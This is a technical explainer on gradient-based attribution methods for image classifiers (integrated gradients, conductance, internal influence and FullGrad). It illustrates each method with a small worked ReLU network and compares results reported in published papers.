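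*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) takes its baselines from the straight line between the original baseline and the image, which is equivalent to giving more weight to gradients near the image. This does not help with black pixels, because a pixel that is black at both ends of the line is black all along it.

### Choosing the path

One can also get from the baseline to the image by changing one pixel at a time. Each pixel's score is then the change in u at its turn:

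| Path from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 1, 1) | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 8/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 4 |
| x1, then x2, then x3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| x2, then x1, then x3 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 4 |

If the path changes x2 first, h1 is still off, so x2 only suppresses u. If the path changes x1 first, h1 is already on when x2 changes, so x2 increases u. Completeness holds in every row, so attributions that sum to the correct total are no evidence that the path was the right one.

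The Shapley-Shubik method switches pixels from their baseline to their input values one at a time and averages over all possible orders. Like IG, it treats symmetric pixels equally, but the two methods can disagree. For the function min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, IG gives the whole value to x1, while Shapley-Shubik gives each pixel one half. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls the choice between them somewhat subjective, and favours IG partly because the number of orders is enormous for an image.

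The straight line passes through dimmed images unlike those in the training data. The network's gradients there may be erratic, and they count as much as those near the actual image. Srinivas and Fleuret raise a related objection, with a counterexample in which IG's scores reflect linear pieces of the function other than the one containing the image.

Researchers have proposed many other paths. Guided IG moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first, and Blur IG starts from a blurred copy of the image and sharpens it. More recently, Spectral IG (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*) uses singular value decomposition to write the difference between image and baseline as a sum of simple patterns, and fades in the largest patterns first. Broad shapes therefore tend to appear before fine texture, which Kim, Lee and colleagues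 suspect causes the noisy gradients. The path still starts at the baseline and ends at the image, so completeness holds.

They compared methods by how much a class score rises when one adds the top-ranked pixels, minus how much of it remains as one removes them. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet18 classifier, Spectral IG scored 0.342, Blur IG 0.312 and ordinary IG 0.159. On photographs of pets, with the same type of network, Blur IG scored higher than Spectral IG, 0.546 to 0.521. Spectral IG took about 16 percent longer than IG. They state that their path is optimal only in how well it approximates the image difference, and that this does not make the scores faithful to the network.

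*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) keeps the path but divides each step's change in the target differently among the pixels. Each pixel's share grows with its squared gradient, but a temperature setting pulls all shares towards equality. The resulting maps were on average about 47 times as stable under small changes to the image as those of the next-best method. On tests that depend only on the ranking of pixels, the average lead was 0.44 percent. Stability alone is weak evidence, since a map that gives every pixel the same score would be very stable. No share is ever exactly zero, so pixels outside a hidden unit's receptive field also get scores, which breaks sensitivity (b).

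### Conductance: attribution through a unit

So far u has been the target. To find out how pixels affect a target through a hidden unit, one can split IG into the parts that pass through each unit of a layer. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this conductance. For pixel i and unit h it is

Condᵢ(h) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) · (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

with both derivatives taken at the same point of the path. In the small network, u can stand in for the class score. Its gradient with respect to h1 is 2 everywhere on the path, and its gradient with respect to h2 is −1. From black, this gives a table of pixels by units:

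| Route | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through h1 | 8/3 | 4/3 | 0 | 4 |
| Through h2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both (IG of u) | 8/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 4 |

The columns sum to the IG map because the chain rule sums over the routes through a layer. The row totals sum to the change in u, so conductance satisfies completeness for every layer.

The row for h2 shows its effect on u. With h2 itself as the target, IG gives (0, 1, −1), with the signs reversed.

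The total conductance of a unit doesn't require the separate pixel scores. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, noticed that adding up the pixels' effects on h simply gives the change in h along the path. The total is therefore

Cond(h) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) · (dh/dα) dα ≈ Σₖ (∂F/∂h at step k) · (h at step k − h at step k−1)

In the small network, h1 rises from 0 to 2 and has a weight of 2, so it scores 4. h2 never changes, so it scores 0. One backward pass per step now covers all units of a layer, whereas Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their experiments to 100 images because their computation scaled poorly. Shrikumar and colleagues call their version neuron integrated gradients. Despite its name, it gives each unit one importance score rather than a heatmap.

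### Internal influence

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, proposed a simpler measure of a unit's importance, internal influence. It is the average of ∂F/∂h over a chosen set of images:

Influence(h) = average of ∂F/∂h over the chosen images

The set of images can be a single image, all images of one class, or the images on the path from a baseline. Leino and colleagues want the measure to depend only on how the network behaves on the chosen images, because its behaviour on images unlike its training data is unpredictable.

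Influence was tested on VGG-16 by keeping only the units in one layer with the strongest influence on a class and setting the rest to zero. The share of chainsaw images the network recognised rose from 14 to 71 percent. When the units were chosen by average activation instead, it rose only to 21 percent. Influence also did better than activation for the other four classes tested.

They then used gradients to map the most influential units back to pixels. For a photograph of a sports car, the maps of the top two units covered a wheel and the side of the car. When they changed the target to the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible", the map of the top unit covered the hard top. They judged these maps by eye.

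Dhamdhere and colleagues object that internal influence can have the wrong sign. Suppose a unit computes −x and the output copies it. When x rises from 0 to 1, the output falls to −1. The unit's conductance is −1, but its influence is +1, because raising the unit would raise the output. The objection holds if influence is read as a measure of contribution, but Leino and colleagues correctly reply that it measures sensitivity, so there is no reason to require completeness.

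### Comparing the scores with the effect of removing units

The usual test is to switch a unit off and see whether the target changes as much as the unit's score predicts. The small network shows that the result depends on what "off" means:

| Measure | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times activation | 4 | −0.5 |
| Internal influence (path from black) | 2 | −1 |
| Total conductance (path from black) | 4 | 0 |
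| Fall in u if the unit is set to 0 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Fall in u if the unit is set to its value on black | 4 | 0 |

Setting units to zero favours gradient times activation, and setting them to their baseline values favours conductance.

Dhamdhere and colleagues switched filters off completely, one at a time, in an image classifier and in a network that rates the sentiment of reviews. For 100 inputs to each network, they correlated the scores with the resulting changes in output. In a second experiment on the image classifier, they used each score to pick a few filters and trained a simple classifier on those filters alone, for four sets of five labels.

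| Score | Correlation, images | Correlation, text | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.9% | 87.8% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5% | 60.5% |

Gradient times activation has the highest correlations, but Dhamdhere and colleagues discount this because removing one filter at a time is nearly the same calculation. Conductance did best on average in the second experiment, which avoids that problem. Switching off the filters with the highest conductance also changed the classifier's prediction after 3.7 filters on average, whereas switching off the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed it for only 5 of 100 images. However, Dhamdhere and colleagues tested internal influence only along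 the path from a baseline, while Leino and colleagues had mainly averaged it over the images of a class.

Shrikumar and colleagues instead set units to their values on a black image, in a classifier of handwritten digits. In the second convolutional layer, neuron integrated gradients with ten steps predicted the change in output with an average error of 255.5. Multiplying the gradient at the actual image by the unit's difference from its baseline value gave an error of 255.3, so integrating along the path brought no benefit in this test. DeepLIFT had an error of 145.7 and took 15 seconds, compared with 564 for neuron integrated gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from the similar errors of the first two methods, since multiplying the gradient by the difference fails when units saturate.

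### What a single importance score hides

The total conductance of h2 is zero because it carries effects of −1 from x2 and +1 from x3 to u, which cancel. If x3 were black, h2 would be 1.5, u would fall to 3.5, and the total for h2 would be −1. A unit with no connection to u would also have a total of zero, but all its pixel scores would be zero too. Summing the absolute values in each row separates the two cases, giving 4 for h1, 2 for h2 and 0 for the unconnected unit.

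h2's zero conductance also depends on the baseline. h2 lowers u by 0.5 on both the actual image and the black one, so there is no difference to attribute to it. Summing a channel over all its positions can cause similar cancellation, because the channel may raise the target at one position and lower it at another.

As a compromise between the full table and its totals, Lundstrom and colleagues suggest adding up conductance only over the pixels in a chosen region. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they chose a region around one light, ranked the units in a convolutional layer of a ResNet-152 by their conductance for that region, and switched off the top 1 percent. The positive scores in the IG map moved from that light to the other, and the network's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996. Switching off the top 1 percent by total conductance instead scattered the map and lowered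 the confidence to 0.939. The regional ranking therefore found units specific to one light that the totals did not reveal, although the check on location used IG maps again and so was not independent of the method.

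## How does FullGrad account for the whole value of a unit?

Integrated gradients explain how far a unit has risen from a baseline. In the small network they leave out the 0.5 that u already has on a black image. FullGrad starts from a formula for the unit's whole value, 4.5, which Srinivas and Fleuret obtain by counting the biases as well as the pixels:

f(x) = Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

The first sum is gradient times input. The second adds up the bias-gradients, where each bias-gradient is a bias in the network multiplied by the target's gradient with respect to that bias. Srinivas and Fleuret use "full-gradients" to mean the pixel gradients and the bias-gradients together. The formula is exact for ReLU networks, but the FullGrad heatmap made from its parts is an approximation.

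### Gradient times input without biases

The formula follows from a simpler fact about networks that have no biases. If one doubles every pixel, every sum in the first layer doubles. The ReLU outputs double too, since positive sums pass unchanged and negative ones still become zero. The same happens in every later layer, so the unit's value doubles. For any factor k ≥ 0,

f(k·x) = k·f(x)

Max-pooling and average pooling keep this property, as Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth show in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021).

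Now suppose one brightens the whole image very slightly, by the factor 1 + ε. By the equation above, the unit's value rises by ε·f(x). The gradient gives the same rise in another form. Pixel i increases by ε·xᵢ, which raises the unit by ε·xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ, and the total is the sum over all pixels. The two results must agree, so

f(x) = Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Without its biases, the small network has h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x3) and u = ReLU(2·h1 − h2). On the image (2, 2, 1), h1 is 4, h2 is 1 and u is 7. The gradient of u is (2, 1, 1), so gradient times input sums to 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, the whole value of u.

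In such a network, gradient times input also equals integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline. Every image on the line from zero to x is a dimmed copy of x, and dimming leaves the gradient unchanged, so the average gradient along the line equals the gradient at x. Hesse and colleagues checked this on three image classifiers, training each with and without biases. The two methods' scores differed by 79 to 98 percent on average with biases and by at most 1.2 percent without them. The smaller difference arose because the integral was approximated.

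### Biases as extra inputs

In a network with biases, the scaling rule fails if only the image is scaled. Doubling the image from (2, 1, 1) to (4, 2, 2) raises u from 4.5 to 10.5, not to 9. Doubling the three biases as well gives h1 = 4, h2 = 1 and u = 9, so the rule holds if the biases count as inputs.

Srinivas and Fleuret complete the proof by giving each bias an extra input that always equals 1 and treating the bias as the weight of that input. The network then has no separate biases, so its value equals the sum of gradient times input over the pixels and the extra inputs. By the chain rule, each extra input contributes b·∂f/∂b, the bias-gradient.

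The backward pass already produces the gradients this requires. The gradient for a bias is the number that arrives at the sum containing it, after the ReLU has passed that number on. In the small network, with x = (2, 1, 1), the parts are:

| Part | Value | Gradient of u | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| x2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bias in h1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Bias in h2 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
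| Bias in u | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 4.5 |

The bias-gradients add up to −1.5, the constant in the linear formula for u near this image. In a ReLU network without biases, this constant is always zero, as *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) notes. *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) writes the constant out layer by layer, multiplying each bias by the active weights between it and the output. Each bias-gradient is one term of the constant, so it shows where in the network that part comes from.

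In a convolutional layer, a filter applies its single bias at every position, so its bias-gradients form a grid, like the channel's activations. For example, h1's filter gave activations of 2 and 1 at two positions. If the target is their sum, 3, the pixel terms are 2, 2 and 1, and the bias-gradient at each position is −1. The total is 5 − 2 = 3.

Three earlier papers had already treated biases as inputs, as one reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper pointed out. Two of them showed that layer-wise relevance propagation reduces to gradient times input in these networks if the biases are included. The third, on DeepLIFT, gave a bias a contribution of −10 in a worked example. In the published version, Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that others had noticed biases complete the sum, but say that nobody had used this observation to build an attribution method. The reviewer considered the extension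 to "implicit" biases the original part of their work.

### Implicit biases

Many networks contain constants that are not bias parameters but have the same effect. The most common source is batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to keep its activations in a similar range during training. Once training is over, it applies fixed numbers:

output = γ · (z − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

Here z is the incoming sum, the mean and variance come from the training data, γ and β are learned, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Multiplying out gives a slope times z plus a constant, which is the effective bias. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, writes it as β − γ·mean/√(variance + ε).

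Suppose the mean is 4, the standard deviation 2, γ is 1 and β is 0.1. If z is 5, the output is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Written as a slope times z plus a constant, this is 0.5 × 5 − 1.9. Counting only β would make the bias 0.1 instead of −1.9, and the parts would no longer add up to the unit's value. Srinivas and Fleuret report that implicit biases are often much larger than explicit ones. This fits Grabska-Barwińska's survey of more than 20 image classifiers, in which setting the biases to zero ruined most of the networks with batch normalisation, while five of the six without it lost less than 1 percent accuracy.

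Smooth nonlinear functions also create implicit biases. At a given input z, one can replace the function σ by its tangent line:

σ(z) = σ′(z)·z + implicit bias

The implicit bias is zero for ReLU, but it can be almost the whole output for the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At z = 5, the sigmoid is 0.993, with 0.033 coming from the slope times z and 0.960 from the implicit bias. Unlike a bias parameter, the implicit bias changes with z.

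An implicit bias can appear even in a function that has no constants. For f = x1·x2 at (1, 1), both gradients are 1, so gradient times input gives 2. Since f is 1, the implicit bias is −1. Srinivas and Fleuret define an implicit bias as whatever the input gradient leaves unaccounted for, which makes the total correct by definition. In a ReLU network, the last term of the equation comes from the network's actual parameters, but in other networks it may simply be a remainder.

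The list of biases also depends on how one writes the network. Another reviewer asked whether the explanation would survive merging batch normalisation into the neighbouring convolutional layer, which leaves the network's function unchanged. Merging replaces two biases with one, and the new bias-gradient is the sum of the old ones, so the total stays the same but its parts change. One could also replace u's own bias of 1 with a new hidden unit, h3 = ReLU(0 + 1), that is always 1. The +1 would then belong to h3. Only the pixel gradients and the total of the bias-gradients are implementation invariant, although Sarpong and Commey list FullGrad itself as invariant.

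### The full-gradients of a hidden unit

Srinivas and Fleuret present the formula for a network's output, but the proof does not require f to be the final layer. A hidden unit is the output of the smaller network below it, so the decomposition also holds for the unit, as in the example above. *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) also applies FullGrad to an intermediate quantity, the score for each class, as a step towards explaining a classifier's uncertainty.

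Only biases with a path to the unit can contribute. Biases in later layers, in other channels of the unit's own layer, and at positions outside its theoretical receptive field have a gradient of zero. The unit's own bias contributes, as does the bias of a sparse autoencoder latent. For a unit in the first layer, its own bias is the only one that contributes. On the image (2, 1, 1), h1's value of 2 is the sum of 3 from the pixels and −1 from its bias.

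For an inactive unit, the target again has to be the sum before the ReLU. On the image (0, 0.5, 0.5), x2 contributes 0.5 to the sum inside h1 and the bias contributes −1, for a total of −0.5. h1 is inactive because the pixels are too dark to offset the bias, not because any pixel suppresses it.

Grabska-Barwińska shows that the split can start at any layer, not just at the pixels. One stops the backward pass at that layer, multiplies each activation there by its gradient, and adds the bias-gradients from the layers above. In the small network, stopping at the hidden layer gives the earlier split of u into what enters it directly, 4 − 0.5 + 1. VGG-16 gave a photograph of a gazelle a score of 23.7 for its class, and a split at any layer adds up to exactly that score. Completeness is therefore no reason to prefer the split that starts from the pixels.

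### Why one score per pixel is not enough

Srinivas and Fleuret's main theoretical argument for including biases is that no ordinary heatmap can have two properties that both seem desirable:

- Weak dependence: on each linear piece, the map stays the same for every image and depends only on the weights and constant of that piece.
- Completeness: there is a rule that recovers the unit's value from the map and the image. The rule need not be a sum, but it has to be the same for every network.

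Weak dependence expresses the idea of sensitivity. If the unit responds to small changes in exactly the same way on two neighbouring images, the map should not differ between them. Completeness expresses the idea of contribution. The proof that they conflict has five steps, for images with D pixels:

1. On a given linear piece, the unit computes w·x + b. This takes D weights and one constant, or D + 1 numbers.
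2. By weak dependence, the map is the same across the piece and is computed from these D + 1 numbers alone.
3. The map has only D scores, so there must be two units with different weights or constants, (w, b) and (w′, b′), that get the same map on the same piece.
4. By completeness, the rule recovers each unit's value from its map and the image. Since both units have the same map, the rule must give the same value for both, so w·x + b = w′·x + b′ for every image on the piece.
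5. Two linear functions that agree throughout a neighbourhood have the same weights and the same constant. This contradicts step 3.

If u's own bias were 2 instead of 1, u would be 5.5 instead of 4.5 on the image (2, 1, 1), but its plain gradient would still be (2, 1, 1). A rule that uses only the gradient and the image therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

Step 3 needs the scores to change continuously with the weights and the constant, an assumption that Srinivas and Fleuret do not state. Without it, D scores would be enough, because one could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits. No sensible heatmap works like this, so the gap matters little in practice. A reviewer pointed out that if the rule could be chosen separately for each network, it could return f(x) regardless of the map, and every map would be complete. Requiring the same rule for every network prevents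 this, and step 4 depends on that requirement.

The result also covers completeness relative to a baseline, where the rule must recover the change in the unit's value and may also use the baseline's map. For example, the one-pixel function ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2) rises from 0 to 1 between x = 1 and x = 2 and is flat elsewhere. Doubling the function doubles the rise, but both functions have zero gradient at the image x = 3 and the baseline x = 0, so the rise cannot be computed from the gradients at those two points. The two gradients are enough if the network has no biases or if the image and the baseline lie on the same linear piece.

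Existing methods lack at least one of the two properties. Srinivas and Fleuret classify the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet as having weak dependence, and integrated gradients and DeepLIFT as having completeness. Gradient times input has neither in a network with biases, because it varies from image to image within the same linear piece and omits the constant term.

The proof does not apply to full-gradients because they use more than D numbers. In the small network, they consist of the pixel gradients (2, 1, 1) and the bias-gradients (−2, −0.5, 1). Both sets stay the same on the image (1, 5, 5). Multiplying the pixel gradients by the new pixels and adding the results to the bias-gradients still gives the unit's value on that image, 10.5.

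But the proof requires only one extra number, since the gradient (2, 1, 1) together with the constant −1.5 already has both properties. On any one piece, a network's biases collapse into a single constant, as they do in a linear model. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that they cannot be collapsed this way, which is true of the network as a whole because the constant changes from piece to piece. In the small network, it is −1.5 when both hidden units are on and 0.5 when only h2 is. The impossibility result is therefore a reason to report the constant along with the heatmap, but not to split it into bias-gradients.

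Weak dependence may also be undesirable. A reviewer objected that it forces the explanation to jump at the border between two pieces. When h2 switches off as x3 rises from 1.49 to 1.51, x3's term in the full-gradient formula drops from 1.49 to 0 and x2's doubles from 1 to 2, although u barely changes. With IG from a black baseline, x3's score only changes from 1.49 to 1.48. Someone who wants similar images to have similar maps therefore has good reason to give up weak dependence.

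### A counterexample to integrated gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret use a function of two inputs to show what can happen without weak dependence:

- f = x1 + 3·x2 if both inputs are at most 1
- f = 3·x1 + x2 if both inputs are above 1
- f = 0 otherwise

They compute IG from the baseline (0, 0) for three images on the second piece, where f is always three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2:

| Image | Share of the path on the first piece | Gradient at the image | IG |
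|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2/3 | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | 1/2 | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | 1/4 | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

IG assigns more relevance to x2 on the first image, equal relevance to both inputs on the second, and more relevance to x1 on the third. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive because f is the same linear function on all three.

The function f is not continuous, whereas a ReLU network always is. At (1, 1), f is 4, but raising x2 by any amount drops it to 0. The effect does not depend on this discontinuity, because it also occurs in the small network, which is continuous. That network's gradient is (2, 1, 1) on both the image (2, 1, 1) and its dimmer copy (1, 0.5, 0.5). From a black baseline, IG gives x2 a score of 1/3 on the brighter image and −1/6 on the dimmer one. The sign changes even though brightening x2 would raise u by the same amount on both.

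The best defense of IG is that it was never meant to measure sensitivity at the image, since *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defines an attribution relative to a baseline. On the path from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5), f rises by 4 on the first piece, where x2 accounts for 3, and by 2 on the second, where x2 accounts for 0.5. The score of 3.5 is therefore x2's correct share of the total rise along this path. On the path to (4, 4), more of the rise occurs where x1 has the larger effect.

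This reply is convincing on one point, that the counterexample reveals no error in IG. But the counterexample does show that an IG map can't be used to predict what would happen if the picture changed slightly. The plain gradient is the right tool for that.

### Do the bias terms help to find the relevant pixels?

Full-gradients respond to every parameter that affects the unit's value, because one can compute that value from the full-gradients and the image. Srinivas and Fleuret count this as an advantage. Adebayo and colleagues had proposed, as a sanity check, that a map should change when one randomises the network's parameters. The plain gradient fails this check for some biases. For example, raising u's own bias from 1 to 2 increases u but leaves the gradient unchanged, whereas the corresponding bias-gradient rises from 1 to 2.

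This advantage is less clear for finding relevant pixels. A larger bias in u raises u by the same amount on every image where u is active. This increase gives no reason to think that x1 now matters more or less than x3, so it seems correct for the pixel map to stay the same.

FullGrad's split between pixels and biases depends on which pixel value counts as zero, as gradient times input does, although Srinivas and Fleuret also present the lack of a baseline as an advantage over IG. Subtracting 1 from every pixel and adjusting the biases to match, as before, changes h1's bias from −1 to +1 and its bias-gradient from −2 to +2. The biases then contribute 2.5 in total instead of −1.5. Sarpong and Commey accordingly describe FullGrad's completeness as relative to a zero baseline.

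Saturation raises a more basic problem. Srinivas and Fleuret apply their method to the saturated function from earlier, f(x) = a − ReLU(b − x) with a = b = 1. At x = 2, the full-gradients assign the function's whole value to the constant a and nothing to b or the pixel. The parts add up to the right total, but unlike IG, they give the pixel no credit for the rise. Computing the parts at x = 0 as well, where a contributes 1 and b contributes −1, shows that brightening the pixel removed b's negative contribution. However, this comparison requires a second image, which is a baseline.

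The best argument for including the bias terms is that the image determines which biases count. A bias contributes only if its ReLU is on and an active path leads from it to the unit, so the bias part differs between images even though the biases are fixed. The bias part can carry a lot of information. In their review of gradient-based methods, Wang and colleagues report that a network classified more than 30 percent of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly from its bias term alone, whereas guessing among the 100 classes would get about 1 percent right. They conclude that researchers should look for ways to trace the contribution of the biases back to the input features. Full-gradients don't do this, since they assign the value to the biases themselves.

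The share of a score that comes from the biases rather than the inputs also varies between networks, even when they perform almost equally well. Hesse and colleagues trained their three classifiers without biases and lost only 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, counting a prediction as correct if the right label was among the top five. Grabska-Barwińska gradually reduced the biases of a trained ResNet-50 to zero while retraining it, and recovered more than 99 percent of its performance. In the original network, the score for the gazelle was 18.3, but the sum of gradient times activation was negative at many layers, so the biases above those layers contributed more than the whole score. In the version without biases, the sum was 20.2 at every layer, equal to the score.

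Srinivas and Fleuret interpret a bias-gradient as the importance of a feature detector, and so of the group of pixels it covers. They note that a missing pixel hardly affects whether a bicycle is recognisable, but a missing wheel affects it much more, and scores for single pixels cannot express this. A bias-gradient has a position in the image and depends on the pixels around that position, but its size is a poor measure of the detector's importance. In the small network, for example, h1 contributes 4 to u, while its bias-gradient is −2. A detector with a bias of zero always has a bias-gradient of zero, however much it contributes to the unit.

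The sign of a score can also mislead. One reviewer gave the example y = 10 − ReLU(b − x). With b = 3 and a pixel value of x = 1, y is 8, made up of 1 from the pixel, −3 from b and 10 from the constant. Placing b's contribution at the pixel's position and adding the two would give the pixel a score of −2, although brightening it raises y.

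## How does FullGrad become a heatmap, and what makes it work?

The full-gradients of a class score in VGG-16 include 4,224 grids of bias-gradients, one for each convolutional channel, in sizes from 224 × 224 down to 14 × 14. Srinivas and Fleuret combine these grids with the gradient-times-input map into a single heatmap, FullGrad. The steps they take before adding up the grids remove most of the information about the biases, so it is not obvious why the heatmap works.

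### From thousands of grids to one heatmap

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Compute gradient times input, and the grid of bias-gradients for every channel of every convolutional layer.
2. Take the absolute value of every number.
3. Rescale each map linearly, so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1.
4. Enlarge each map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation.
5. Add all the maps up.

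If ψ stands for steps 2 to 4, the heatmap is

FullGrad(x) = ψ(x · ∂f/∂x) + Σ ψ(bias-gradients of one channel)

where the sum runs over all channels of all convolutional layers. Srinivas and Fleuret report that this way of adding gave the sharpest maps, because each channel votes separately on which positions matter. In their example from VGG-16, no intermediate layer's bias-gradients outlined the object well, but the combined map did. Judging by eye, they found that FullGrad fills in objects and stays within their outlines, whereas gradient maps mostly show edges and Grad-CAM shows broad regions.

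The heatmap no longer adds up to the target's value, because step 2 removes the signs and step 3 removes the magnitudes. Biases in fully connected layers have no position in the image, so the map omits them. Wang and colleagues point out that dropping these biases and enlarging the grids makes FullGrad deviate from the exact formula. Srinivas and Fleuret themselves call the heatmap approximate. Changing ψ, or leaving out the multiplication by the image, could restore either completeness or weak dependence, but not both, because the result is still one score per pixel.

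### The small network with and without signs

The small network has no grids to enlarge. As a stand-in for enlargement, one can split each bias-gradient evenly over the pixels that its unit reads. h1 reads x1 and x2, h2 reads x2 and x3, and u depends on all three. On the image (2, 1, 1), without any rescaling, this gives:

| Part | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
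| Bias-gradient of h1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Bias-gradient of h2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Bias-gradient of u | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Signed map | 3.33 | 0.08 | 1.08 | 4.5 |
| Absolute map | 5.33 | 2.58 | 1.58 | 9.5 |

The signed map adds up to 4.5, the value of u. The absolute map adds up to 9.5, more than twice that, and reverses the order of x2 and x3. The negative bias of h1 cancels x2's own contribution in the signed map but makes x2 look more relevant in the absolute map.

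Each order has some support. Setting x1, x2 and x3 to black one at a time lowers u by 4, 1.5 and 1, the same order as in the absolute map. Integrated gradients from a black baseline gave (8/3, 1/3, 1), the same order as in the signed map. So here the absolute map better reflects the effect of removing a pixel, though it cannot show whether a pixel raises or lowers u.

### Rescaling cancels the biases

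Suppose the absolute bias-gradients of one channel are (0, 0.001, 0.003) at three positions, and those of another are (4, 0, 1). Rescaling each channel to the range from 0 to 1 turns them into (0, 0.33, 1) and (1, 0, 0.25). A channel that peaks at 0.003 then has the same weight in the heatmap as one that peaks at 4. Rescaling also exaggerates small differences within a channel, since a nearly flat map with values between 3.99 and 4 is stretched over the same range.

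The effect on the biases is more drastic. All positions in a channel share one bias b, so the bias-gradient at each position is b times the gradient g there. After steps 2 and 3, the value at a position is

(|b|·|g| − |b|·min|g|) / (|b|·max|g| − |b|·min|g|) = (|g| − min|g|) / (max|g| − min|g|)

and b has dropped out. With gradients (0, 1, 4), a bias of 0.01 and a bias of −100 both give (0, 0.25, 1). Only a bias of exactly zero makes a difference, because the channel's map is then blank. The same holds for the effective biases of batch normalisation, which are also constant across a channel.

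FullGrad's published formula sums rescaled gradient maps from many layers, and the biases determine only which channels are included. This undercuts the claimed advantage that full-gradients respond to every parameter that affects the target. In a ReLU network, changing a convolutional bias without making it zero or switching any ReLU on or off changes the full-gradients but leaves the FullGrad heatmap unchanged. Rescaling all channels of a layer together would preserve the biases' relative sizes within that layer.

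Giving every channel's grid equal weight also favours the deeper layers, which have more channels. In VGG-16, the last six convolutional layers supply 3,072 of the 4,224 grids, all of them 28 × 28 or 14 × 14, while the full-resolution gradient times input map counts as only one more. If a hidden unit depends strongly on three channels in the layer below and very weakly on 500 others, all 503 get the same weight, which should make the heatmaps of different units at the same position look more alike.

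### The best post-processing depends on the test

Srinivas and Fleuret tried other versions of ψ on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In the first task, they tried to turn an 8 into a 3 by removing the pixels that count as evidence for 8 and against 3, and measured how far the network's log-odds moved towards 3. In the second, they blacked out the pixels with the lowest scores and measured the relative change in the network's output, which should be small if those pixels are irrelevant. Neither version of FullGrad in these tests includes the rescaling step.

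| Method | 8 to 3 (higher is better) | Change, 50% removed (lower is better) | Change, 70% removed | Change, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| Gradient | 11.92 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.44 |
| FullGrad with absolute values | 8.26 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| FullGrad with signs | 12.93 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.63 |

Keeping the signs gave the best result on the first task but reduced accuracy on the second. The lead on the first task is small relative to the standard deviations, which are around 18 to 21. The signed version also did worse on the main tests with photographs. Leaving out the rescaling helped with pixel removal on MNIST, but not on ImageNet or CIFAR-100.

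Integrated gradients did best on the second task. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect this is because the digits are black and white and removed pixels are set to black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients give every black pixel a score of zero, which fits this task because blacking out a black pixel changes nothing.

"Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization" recommends choosing the post-processing according to the tests that matter for the application. This is sensible, but it weakens those tests as evidence. The paper says the standard ψ suits pixel removal on photographs, so FullGrad's good results there partly reflect a choice made with such tests in mind. Anyone who applies FullGrad to hidden units has to choose ψ again, because what works for class scores on photographs may not work for a different target.

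### How much the biases contribute in VGG-16

Grabska-Barwińska, Rannen-Triki and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Visual Explanations for Deep Image Classifiers*, questioned whether the biases explain FullGrad's success. They split up VGG-16's score of 23.7 for the gazelle photograph from the previous section:

| Part | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 15.7 |
| Biases of the first 12 convolutional layers | 0.32 |
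| Biases of the last convolutional layer | 4.03 |
| Biases of the three fully connected layers | 3.64 |

The first 12 convolutional layers together supply little more than 1 percent of the score. The last convolutional layer supplies far more, but its bias-gradients were not focused on the gazelle. Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues also mapped the gradient times activation at each hidden layer, and these maps all centred on the gazelle.

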